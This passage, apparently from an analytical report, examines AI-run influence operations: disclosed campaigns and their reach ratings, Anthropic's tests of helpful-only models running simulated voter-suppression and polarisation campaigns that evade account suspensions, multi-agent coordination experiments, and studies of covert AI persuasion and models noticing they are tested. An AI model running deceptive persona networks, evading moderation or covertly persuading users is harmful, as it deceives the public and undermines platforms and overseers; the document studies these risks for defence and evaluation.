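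One of Meta's takedowns probably removed the same network that ran the Iranian campaign, since the follower count, the American cities and the anti-Republican memes all match. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) reports that Meta removed four Facebook accounts and 31 Instagram accounts run from Iran. Combat Antisemitism Movement's *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas* (2026), a statement from an advocacy group, cites Meta's disclosure that the personas were activists, students and graphic designers in Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, and that about 79,400 accounts followed at least one of the Instagram accounts.

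If so, Meta's findings confirm that the accounts were fake, were run from Iran by people, and had a sizeable following. They are weaker evidence that agents ran the accounts. Axios reports only that the operators used AI to make some of the content, including memes, and a few people could run 35 accounts by hand. A large following doesn't require autonomous agents either. A Russian network that Meta removed for interfering in Armenia's June 2026 election had 51 accounts and pages, with about 9,600 followers on Facebook and 10,400 on Instagram. It also included a persona that was probably AI-generated.

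The most direct evidence of an agent's role would be a record of its sessions, showing what it was told and what it did. Anthropic and OpenAI have such records for activity on their own services, but a group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers keeps the records itself. A platform can see that software opened an account or scheduled a post, but an ordinary script can do both, so the platform may not be able to tell whether a language model made the decisions.

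Sellek disputes the purpose of IntelEye's work but admits that autonomous agents controlled live accounts, so it is reasonable to treat agent-run accounts as established. The broader claim, that agents ran the Iranian and Chinese campaigns from sign-up to coordination, depends mainly on what US officials and other investigators told the newspaper.

Ten days later, *Ben-Gvir's secret online army?* (Ettinger, 2026) reported that the watchdog FakeReporter had found another Israeli campaign, with more than 100 AI-generated profiles posing as Israelis. They promoted messages from the far-right party Otzma Yehudit and attacked its rivals and allies. Less information is available about the technology than in the previous case, and it is unclear whether agents or people ran the profiles.

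### How far the campaigns spread

Companies commonly rate the reach of an operation on the Breakout Scale, which comes from the Brookings Institution. As Anthropic and OpenAI apply it, the six categories are roughly as follows:

- **Category One:** the material stays on one platform, with no sign of wider spread.
- **Category Two:** it appears on several platforms, but there is no evidence that real communities have picked it up.
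- **Category Three:** it appears on several platforms, with some indication that it has reached real audiences.
- **Category Four:** it breaks into mainstream media.
- **Categories Five and Six:** it has effects beyond media coverage, such as broad public attention or a change in policy.

The companies rated their own cases:

| Campaign | Main role of the AI | Known size | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
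| Kenyan grassroots posts | Wording posts | Batches of 50 | One |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | Writing comments and drawing cartoons | No total available | One |
| French agency | Rewriting articles for automatic publication | About 70 sites and 250 commenting accounts | Two |
| Malaysian platform | Building and helping to run the system | About 1,000 accounts | Two |
| MEK-linked operation | Working as a shared agent with memory | Over 500 channels monitored | Two |
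| Bangladeshi fake news | Producing fixed batches | At least 300 stories | Three |
| UAE-linked operation | Preparing documents under standing instructions | About 300 accounts | Three |
| International Burke Institute | Writing promotional posts | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Low Three |
| "Fish Food" | Writing posts and comments | 1.4 million subscribers on the main Telegram channel | High Three |
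| "Trolling Stone" | Writing articles and comments | Pages with a few hundred followers | Low Four |
| "No Bell" | Writing articles | 53 articles under one false byline | Low Four |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Writing scripts and managing staff | Daily FM broadcasts | Four |

The campaigns in the September investigation have no published rating. The Iranian campaign belongs in at least Category Two, since Meta found it on both Facebook and Instagram. It belongs in Category Three if a good share of its followers were real Americans who responded to the posts. IntelEye's campaign probably belongs in Category One or Two, given Sellek's description of the results.

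The campaigns that gave AI the most responsibility did not have the highest ratings. All three in Category Four relied on outlets that already had an audience, such as a radio station or a regional news site, and in each a person directed the AI's work. Anthropic likewise found the widest authentic reach where state media distributed the material. These findings are consistent with audiences being harder to obtain than text, since an agent can write a comment in seconds but a trusted outlet takes longer to build.

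In the "Fish Food" case, a user connected to Rybar, a Russian media network, generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Differences in wording may have had some effect, but audience size is a much more likely explanation for such a large gap.

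The scale has some odd results because it measures what kinds of places material reaches more than how many people see it. "Trolling Stone" received single-digit engagement on typical Facebook posts, yet it rates above Rybar's network because a few regional news sites carried its articles. The boundary between Categories Two and Three is also unclear. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three after finding matching videos on several channels, even though it had no evidence of an audience beyond those channels. It put the French network in Category Two because its material hadn't spread beyond its own sites and accounts. The difference may be that some of the Bangladeshi channels belonged to other people, but Anthropic couldn't identify all of them.

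The scale was designed for public influence, so it is also a poor measure of harm to individuals. An operation that deceives 30 carefully chosen people may matter more than one that reaches 30,000 uninterested strangers. The MEK operation is only in Category Two, but an Iranian who confided in the false activist could be in serious danger if the conversation or the resulting profile leaked.

### Why the public record is lopsided

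The operations that companies disclose are probably unrepresentative. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases it had found. Companies also can't disclose operations they haven't noticed, so groups that avoid mistakes that expose them are less likely to appear in any report. The Iranian state employees in Anthropic's report hid their location to gain access to Claude, then repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversation. The French network published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other.

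Campaigns that use open-weight models are even harder to count. As an invented example, suppose that 100 campaigns a year use commercial chatbots and the developers expose 30 of them. Another 100 use open-weight models on their own machines, and outside investigators expose only three. The public would know of 33 campaigns, 91% of them involving a commercial chatbot, although the real share was half. Published cases will therefore overstate how often campaigns use the services with the best monitoring and understate how often they use models that nobody monitors.

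Operators also divide their work between services, so even a company that monitors its own service well may see only a fragment of a campaign. The "No Bell" user appears to have made images with Google's Gemini. The Bangladeshi operator needed another model for images because Claude could not generate them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an actor whose "A2Z" operation OpenAI had disrupted and who later turned up in an operation that Anthropic exposed. If two companies each report part of the same campaign and nobody connects the reports, it looks like two small campaigns.

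OpenAI nearly missed the later part of another campaign. In October 2025, the user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. The model refused. The campaign apparently went ahead with other tools, and OpenAI learned of this only because the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit a progress report.

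Counts by country have a similar weakness. Since it began publishing its takedowns, Meta has attributed 53 networks to Russia, 41 to Iran and 14 to China. These totals show how many separate networks Meta found and could trace. They don't measure the size of each country's effort, because one network may have ten accounts or thousands, and the Chinese status reports describe a single programme with hundreds of staff.

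The evidence on reach is biased in both directions. Some campaigns have a low rating only because a developer interrupted them early, and a successful campaign that nobody recognised as fake would be missing. But a campaign with a large audience is more likely to attract journalists and platform investigators, so failed campaigns that reached few people may be missing too. The disclosed cases are good evidence of what campaign runners have tried, but they cannot establish how well the average campaign works.

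These cases are also slightly out of date. The influence operations in Anthropic's September report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable or Mythos class. Investigations take months, and operators often use whatever model is cheap or easy to obtain. An agent's performance in a campaign from early 2026 therefore probably understates what a campaign runner could do with the best models at the end of the year.

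## Testing whether an agent can run a campaign by itself

Investigators who expose a campaign can rarely tell how much of the work an AI model did. A developer can measure this more directly by having a model run a whole campaign in a simulated world and checking how much of it the model completes. Anthropic has published results from such a test for a series of Claude models. In September 2026, its Mythos 5.1 model scored close to the maximum, and Anthropic could neither confirm nor rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for running deceptive campaigns almost unaided.

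### Why the test uses a model that doesn't refuse

The versions of Claude that Anthropic releases refuse these tasks, so Anthropic runs the test on helpful-only versions.

A model's ability to run a campaign matters even if it is trained to refuse, because safeguards can fail. Someone may find a wording that gets past the training, or split a campaign into pieces that each look harmless. Such a failure would do limited damage if the model couldn't run a campaign anyway, so much more depends on the refusals, and on the developer noticing when they fail, if the model is capable of running one.

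A helpful-only model's score is closer to a worst case than to typical misuse, since ordinary customers can't use that model. A campaign runner with money and patience might still exceed that score by building better tools around a model than the testers did.

### Two campaigns on simulated platforms

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the report that accompanied the model's release, sets out the original method. The testers connect the model to tools for simulated social media platforms and give it one of two assignments:

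- **Voter suppression:** run an astroturfing campaign that lowers turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate.
- **Domestic polarisation:** find the fault lines between demographic groups in a country and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each culture.

The testers put mock moderation and other obstacles in the model's way, such as account suspensions. They run each scenario three times at each of three levels of friction, for a total of nine simulations per scenario. They then score the model against 70 success criteria, including whether the accounts post at realistic times for the places they claim to be in and whether the model changes its content in response to engagement data. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test, notes that this covers the whole campaign and not just the writing.

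A model assigned the marketing firm's campaign against the cap on short lets would have to keep its "residents" active during British waking hours, identify which complaints about the cap drew replies, and continue after the platform removed some of the accounts. Its score would be the average share of the 70 criteria it met.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression | Domestic polarisation |
|---|---|---|
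| Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 57.1% | 46.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Mythos 5 (same underlying model as Fable 5) | 67.1% | 46.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 50.8% | 43.3% |

Opus 4.8 met about 51 of the 70 criteria for voter suppression, while Sonnet 4.6 met about 29. Every model found polarisation harder.

### Recovering from suspensions

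Opus 4.8 met about 11 more criteria than Opus 4.7 in the voter suppression scenario, mainly because it recovered from errors and kept going when the simulated platforms suspended accounts or tried to detect them. Anthropic found a negligible difference in the quality of the two models' content and in how well they handled routine tasks.

A model that can handle account suspensions takes over some of the account maintenance that people still had to do after text became easy to generate. It also weakens one of platforms' main defences, because removing accounts achieves less if the campaign quickly adapts.

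A more capable model isn't necessarily better at running a campaign by itself. Mythos 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 overall but scored lower in both scenarios. Anthropic attributes the lower score in the voter suppression scenario to weaker management of the network, with patterns of activity that made the accounts easier to detect. In the polarisation scenario, Mythos 5 struggled to keep its accounts coordinated after the simulated platforms flagged them as inauthentic.

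Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 places the model well below Opus 4.8. When Anthropic released Sonnet 5, it still judged that its models would need substantial human direction for many steps of a real campaign.

### A harder test, and a model that nearly topped it

In July 2026 Anthropic rebuilt the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that both platform defences and the methods of campaign runners had become more sophisticated. Anthropic kept the two scenarios but changed much of the rest:

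- The model now has to find phone numbers and email addresses before it can create accounts.
- It can read replies to its own posts.
- The simulated operator may change the campaign's objective halfway through.
- The three difficulty levels now depend on the number of personas, the range of platforms and the length of the campaign, instead of the amount of friction.
- Each scenario runs eight times at each level, and the published score is the median at the hardest level, out of 32.

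Anthropic also revised the scoring rules to make grading more consistent, and reran three older models on the new test. On 1 September, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, added another result.

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Domestic polarisation (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Mythos 5 (same underlying model as Fable 5) | 24.0 | 23.5 |
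| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Mythos 5.1 (same underlying model as Fable 5.1) | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Converting these scores into percentages and comparing them with the earlier ones would be misleading. Opus 4.8 would appear to have become worse at voter suppression (from 73% to 66%) and much better at polarisation (from 55% to 75%), though the model hadn't changed.

The ranking of the models also changed. Opus 4.8 scored six points higher than Mythos 5 on voter suppression in the old test but lower in the new one, possibly because the old test varied the amount of friction, which favored Opus 4.8's ability to recover, while the new one varies the size of the campaign. A small lead on either test is weak evidence that one model would be more dangerous than another in practice.

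Mythos 5.1's lead is harder to dismiss. It beat the next-best model by 5.5 points in voter suppression and 2.5 in polarisation, and its scores were near the maximum.

### What "by itself" means

Anthropic uses the test to help judge whether a model has reached either of two thresholds. A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps in a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships and exploit trust on its own, and to change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

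Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive for two reasons. First, the test is saturated, meaning the model performs so close to the maximum score that the test no longer separates models near the threshold. Second, Claude simulated the people the model tried to influence, so the test could not show whether a real person would come to trust the model or keep a changed belief.

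Both reasons are sound, but they create a problem for the threshold. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5 described Tier 2 only in terms of end-to-end operation, targeting and limited oversight. The full definition may always have included the requirements about trust and belief. With those requirements, no score against a simulated audience can establish that a model has reached Tier 2, so Anthropic will need another kind of evidence.

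Anthropic's accounts of the test also don't include the score at which the Tier 2 range begins, so outsiders can't tell how far below it Opus 5 scored. Anthropic described Opus 5 as "well below" the capability needed for an autonomous operation, but in the polarisation scenario Mythos 5.1 scored only 2.5 points higher.

It is also unclear how to measure 10% human oversight. By the earlier estimate, the marketing firm would have needed 8 to 38 people to write its 30,000 posts by hand. If the limit refers to working time, the firm could keep up to three full-time employees on the campaign at the upper end of that estimate. If it refers to decisions, an employee could approve almost 3,000 of the posts. One person who sets the goal and chooses the targets might do far less than 10% of the work while making every important decision.

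### When each persona has its own agent

In Anthropic's test, one model manages a whole network of accounts. Someone running a campaign could instead give each persona its own agent and leave the agents to work together. Orlando and colleagues studied this arrangement in their simulated social network.

All 50 agents ran on Llama 3.3, an open-weight model. The researchers based the ordinary agents' profiles on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Half of these agents shared the campaign's politics and half opposed them. Each simulation lasted 50 rounds. In every round, an agent received up to 100 recommended posts, saw how its own earlier posts had done, and could then post, reply, repost, follow another account or stay silent.

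In the version with planning meetings, each campaign agent made three recommendations, and a separate agent combined them into a list of five strategies for everyone to follow. The main results, averaged over three runs, were as follows:

| Measure | Shared goal only | Knew teammates | Also planned together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' reposts that boosted teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Campaign agents' comments addressed to teammates | 48% | 63% | 65% |
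| Possible links between teammates that formed | 74% | 89% | 89% |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts (maximum 1) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in what they reposted (maximum 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the campaign's hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Reposts by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

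The researchers measured how similar two posts were by turning each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculating the cosine of the angle between the lists, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. They compared agents' reposting in a similar way, giving each agent a list based on the posts it had shared.

Knowing one's teammates works almost as well as planning together for building the network, since agents that knew their teammates formed as many links as those that also held meetings. The finding is less accurate for how the agents used those links. Knowing their teammates accounted for less than half of the total increase in overlapping reposts and in use of the hashtag, and about 60% of the increase in reposts by ordinary agents. A campaign without planning would therefore still have a tightly connected network, but less reach.

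The coordination may also not have been fully spontaneous. The researchers say they gave the agents no explicit guidelines for coordinating, but their appendix describes the prompt that named the teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". The agents still worked out the details, but the names alone may not explain the whole difference between the first two versions.

Before the campaign agents knew who their teammates were, their posts already scored 0.89 for similarity, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary agents, which ran on the same model but had different profiles. Learning who their teammates were raised the score by only 0.01. The posts were probably so similar because the campaign agents had all received nearly the same instructions. This suggests that giving many agents the same goal can leave a pattern that platforms could detect even if the agents never communicate,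 at least when nobody has told them to vary their writing.

The agents' explanations show how they came to coordinate. Several reposted a message because teammates had already shared it or because it had attracted engagement. In the groups that held meetings, agents recommended boosting successful posts and using the same key phrases, much as human-run campaigns do.

More coordination brought the campaign more reposts, but not more conversation or a more varied audience. Agents that already shared the campaign's politics also took up the hashtag far more readily, with over 80% doing so after seeing 10 or fewer campaign posts. If the same held for the flat company's campaign, its agents would mostly energise residents who already disliked the cap.

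### From the simulation to a real platform

#### The audience

Both tests used simulated users instead of human readers, and those users ran on the same family of models as the campaign. A model may be unusually likely to accept arguments written in its own style, or it may be more likely than a busy person to read and answer a stranger's post.

Simulated users also have fewer other things to look at. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, campaign agents made up a fifth of the population, and half of each agent's recommendations came from randomly chosen accounts that it didn't follow, so the ordinary agents could hardly avoid the campaign. In a city of 300,000 people, the marketing firm's 200 personas would be fewer than one account for every thousand residents, and most residents might never see them. Simulated engagement is therefore poor evidence of how far a real campaign would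 spread, and it can't replace experiments on how people's opinions change.

#### The platform's defences

Anthropic based the bans and rate limits in its mock platform on the behaviour of real platforms, but a mock platform can include only the defences its designers know about and think to add. Real platforms keep some of their methods secret and change them when campaigns adapt. They can also search months of records for links between accounts.

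Getting accounts at all may also be harder, since most of the ones IntelEye bought didn't work. Anthropic's newer test is more realistic because it requires the agent to find phone numbers and email addresses, but the testers still decide how unreliable a simulated seller is.

The simulation by Orlando and colleagues had a recommendation system but no moderators, so it shows how agents organise themselves when nobody is trying to stop them. In Anthropic's test, the platforms did flag Mythos 5's network, which then lost coordination.

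#### The scoring

The percentages in Anthropic's first test give every criterion equal weight, although some matter much more than others. Suppose one agent meets 50 of the 70 criteria but loses all its accounts a week before the council votes. Another meets only 42 but keeps most of its accounts until the vote. The first agent scores 71% and the second 60%, even though only the second still has a campaign in the final week.

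An agent can also have a high average score but a much lower chance of finishing a campaign. If it recovers from each wave of suspensions 95% of the time, it will survive ten independent waves only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A test that awards points for each recovery would make this agent look more dependable than it is.

But a campaign doesn't need an agent with a perfect score, because a person can step in when the agent gets stuck. If the marketing firm needs one employee to deal with suspended accounts while the agent does everything else, the agent has still replaced most of the staff. Tier 1, which concerns partial automation, may therefore be the more useful threshold for judging how much cheaper campaigns become.

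#### The number of runs

Small differences between models could easily be due to chance. On the first test, Mythos Preview scored 2.4 percentage points higher than Opus 4.7 in voter suppression, a gap of fewer than two criteria, but scored lower in polarisation. Anthropic gives no margins of error for these scores.

Eight runs are better than three, and a median is less sensitive to one strange result. But a median of 29.5 doesn't show how well the best and worst runs did. The best run may matter more than the typical one, because an operator who can tolerate some failures could start several campaigns and put more effort into whichever survived.

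Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that three runs of each version are too few to detect small differences. They don't report significance tests for the network links because each version provides only three data points. They report strong statistical significance for the overlap in reposts, but they calculated it across pairs of agents. The ten agents in each run form 45 pairs, which aren't independent because each agent belongs to nine of them. The direction of the results is plausible, but the very low p-values make them look more certain than three runs can justify. All the runs also used the same model, hashtag and kind of platform.

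#### Models that recognise a test

Some models can tell that a situation isn't real. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. This awareness has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. In an influence test, a model that suspects its audience is fake might score too low because it makes less effort, or too high because it takes risks that would quickly expose a real network.

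#### Models that Anthropic didn't test

The published influence scores cover only Claude models, and Anthropic produced them itself. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, separately tested Opus 5's hacking ability and alignment, and the research group METR examined Mythos 5.1's capacity for AI research, but neither exercise provides an outside check on the influence scores. The scores also can't show how models from OpenAI or Google, or the Chinese open-weight models used in the campaigns exposed in September, would perform on the same tasks.

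Those campaigns show that people don't wait for a model to pass a test before they use it. Even a crude campaign may be worth running if it costs very little, so a model that falls short of Tier 2 can already be useful to someone who runs campaigns.

#### A more realistic test

Anthropic is developing a new evaluation to reflect these conditions more closely. Adding human participants would address the biggest weakness, but deceiving people without their consent would repeat the ethical problem with the University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit. Volunteers on a closed network, such as the private Mastodon server that Doshi and colleagues built, could consent, though they might be more suspicious than ordinary users.

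Testing the platform's detection would be easier. A social media company could run its own detection systems on the activity records of the simulated accounts and report how many it would have caught and how soon. Nobody would have to see the campaign, and the company wouldn't have to reveal how its detectors work.

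## How much fake accounts and AI persuasion change opinion

Finding out whether the flat company's campaign would change anyone's mind requires experiments on people, because simulated audiences can't show this. Researchers have measured three things: how much one conversation changes one person's opinion, how many real people a campaign reaches, and how much an apparent majority changes what people believe others think. A large effect on one is weak evidence of a large effect on the others. A fake resident could persuade almost everyone it talks to without affecting opinion across the city, because hardly anyone talks to it. A group of 200 fake residents could convince a councillor that the city opposes the cap, even if they persuade nobody to oppose it.

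### One conversation, one person

The strongest results come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model that argued for the proposal, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Half of the conversations lasted at least 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

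| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The debaters lost to the AI again even after coaching, in which they practised against it and saw what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They included four world champions, chose the issues, and were paid to research them beforehand.

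The AI seems to have won because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

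A sock puppet posing as a local resident will not be believed for long if it answers every comment within a second, at 300 words a time. To be convincing, it has to accept roughly the limits on length and speed that the researchers imposed, and under those limits it argues about as well as a coached champion debater. That is no longer superhuman, but it is still far better than most hired commenters could manage, and much cheaper.

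The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect among those who replied had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. A campaign that wants to influence a vote therefore has to reach people shortly before it or keep going back to them.

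### Covert argument in ordinary use

People in these experiments were paid to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when they aren't. They built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT, recruited registered voters from three US states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

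- One group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks.
- Another used a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- The last group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

To compare the results, the researchers treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. The open conversation moved the vote by 21 percentage points in the intended direction. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect on the vote could be zero. A more sensitive three-question measure showed a small effect from the covert argument, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

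The covert version had few chances to bring up basic income and did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had chosen the subject because it connects to jobs, money and the effects of AI. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the argument, so Velez and colleagues added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it.

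But the argument's rarity explains only part of the gap. Even among people who met the argument, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of the open conversation's. A passing mention is a weaker treatment than a sustained debate, and the sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one. Timing probably contributed too, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Covert effects were about three times the average among participants whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, though the researchers picked out this group after the fact.

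Participants given the covert version also rated the service as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A campaign using fake accounts has less to lose from this reaction because it has no customers.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment that, unlike either of these studies, put fake people into a real public discussion. They did not tell the people they were arguing with. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes four months of posting in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community of almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A poster who changes their mind, even partly, awards the commenter a "delta".

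The accounts were semi-automated. For each suitable new post, models wrote 16 possible replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher then checked the reply for harmful content, and the account published it after a delay, typically around 15 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. Personalised replies also drew on the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments. "Community-aligned" replies came from a model trained on comments that had previously earned deltas.

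| Source of the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic AI | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary commenters | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The comparison with ordinary commenters, which gives the headline result of three to six times the human rate, is the weakest part of the study. The researchers randomised the type of AI reply, but not whether a post got an AI or a human reply. Their system filtered out posts that needed recent knowledge and produced one carefully selected answer, while the human figure includes every comment made directly under a post, however hasty. They also analysed only 478 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on, because the rest were later deleted. The Decoder gives totals of 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, or about 8%, which is lower than the study's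 rates, probably because it includes follow-up comments.

The comparison between personalised and generic replies is more reliable, because posts were randomly assigned to get one or the other. Profiling the post's author made almost no difference. This suggests that a decent generic argument would work about as well for the marketing firm as one tailored to a resident's age and politics, at least among people who have asked to be challenged. A delta also records only what someone was willing to say that day, so it doesn't show that the new opinion lasted.

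No user suggested during the experiment that an AI had written the comments. The experiment drew fierce criticism after the forum's moderators told the community about it in April 2025. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes criticism that the participants had not given informed consent. Reddit's top lawyer, Ben Lee, called the project "improper and highly unethical", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, and said the company was considering legal action. A data-protection official told SWI swissinfo.ch that she was concerned about the profiling of users.

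The university at first stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* then reported that the researchers hadn't followed recommendations from the university's ethics committee. The university promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before any such experiment, and said the results would not be published. The abstract is therefore likely to remain the main account of the experiment, and few universities will want to repeat the work. People who run covert influence campaigns don't need ethics approval, so they may end up knowing more about AI persuasion than researchers do.

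### Multiplying the effect by the reach

A campaign's total effect on opinion is the number of people in each audience multiplied by the average effect on each of them. Suppose 30,000 of the city's 300,000 residents see at least one post from the flat company's 200 personas. Of these, 1,500 get into a long exchange with a persona, and the other 28,500 just scroll past a few comments. If the long exchanges work as well as the open conversation in the American experiment and the passing comments work as well as the covert chatbot, then:

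- 1,500 × 21% = 315 people
- 28,500 × 1% = 285 people

The campaign would change the position of about 600 residents, or 0.2% of the city. The second figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval that runs from about 460 people moving away from the campaign's position to about 1,050 moving toward it. If the effect of the long exchanges fades as it did in the British policy experiments, only about 45 of the 315 will still hold the new view several months later.

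A shift of 0.2% could decide only a very close vote. The company could increase it more by reaching a larger audience than by making its personas more persuasive. Making them 50% more persuasive, which is roughly the AI's lead over the debaters, would persuade 300 more people, while tripling the audience would persuade 1,200 more. Audience size also varies far more than persuasiveness, as the Rybar tweets showed. Hackenburg and colleagues make the same point about mass persuasion and add that platforms' identity checks may keep a persuasive AI from reaching its targets.

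Both percentages come from chatbots that people used knowingly or from paid conversations, so they may not apply to fake posts. Fake posts could have less effect because they are short, easy to ignore and often come from strangers with no reputation. They could also have more effect, because a resident may give more weight to an apparent neighbour than to software, and everyone else in the thread can see a reply to one person. The example illustrates the calculation and is not a forecast.

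Evidence from real campaigns is limited, and most of it points to small effects. During the Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and Schroeder and colleagues cite research that found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. In a talk summarised in CREST's *Disinformation* (2025), Jacob Shapiro said that people often overstate the impact of such campaigns and that there was little evidence of language models amplifying propaganda. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* notes that a Russia-linked operation's posts "earned little reach" despite the elaborate fake institute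 behind them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that the persuasive power seen in studies has not carried over to the real world at all. He reasons that if such power were available to every political campaign and intelligence agency, its effects ought to be visible by now. This is a fair challenge to treating laboratory results as a forecast. But a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so it would miss a shift of 0.2 points and probably one of 2 points as well. The lack of visible effects is therefore good evidence against enormous effects, but it can't rule out a small shift in a close election.

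### The synthetic-consensus argument

Persuasion one person at a time may not be what a fake crowd is for. According to Schroeder and colleagues, people adjust their opinions to what they take to be normal among their peers, more than to evidence, so a chorus of seemingly independent voices can shift opinion even if no single voice argues well. The argument has four premises:

1. A campaign can make many accounts pass as separate people.
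2. People who see those accounts change their estimate of what others think.
3. People then move their own opinions or behaviour towards that estimate.
4. Enough people do so for the false majority to become partly real.

Schroeder and colleagues expect the harms they describe mainly where platforms reward engagement and coordinated messages. They think a move to smaller communities or verified news outlets could reduce those harms.

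#### Passing as separate people

The Zurich accounts went four months without anyone publicly suspecting AI. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people distinguished AI text from human text only 50 to 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Together, these findings are good evidence that one account can pass as one person. The Zurich experiment didn't test whether accounts can pass as 200 unconnected people, which is harder because readers and platforms can compare the accounts with each other.

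#### Changing what people think others think

There is surprisingly little direct evidence that fake accounts and AI persuasion change opinion, although everything that follows depends on this premise. Researchers have shown that a campaign can change what people see others *discussing*. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) presents an interview with Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University, who tracked 11 invented stories about extravagant purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, and his wife. A Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 planted the stories and paid influencers to spread them.

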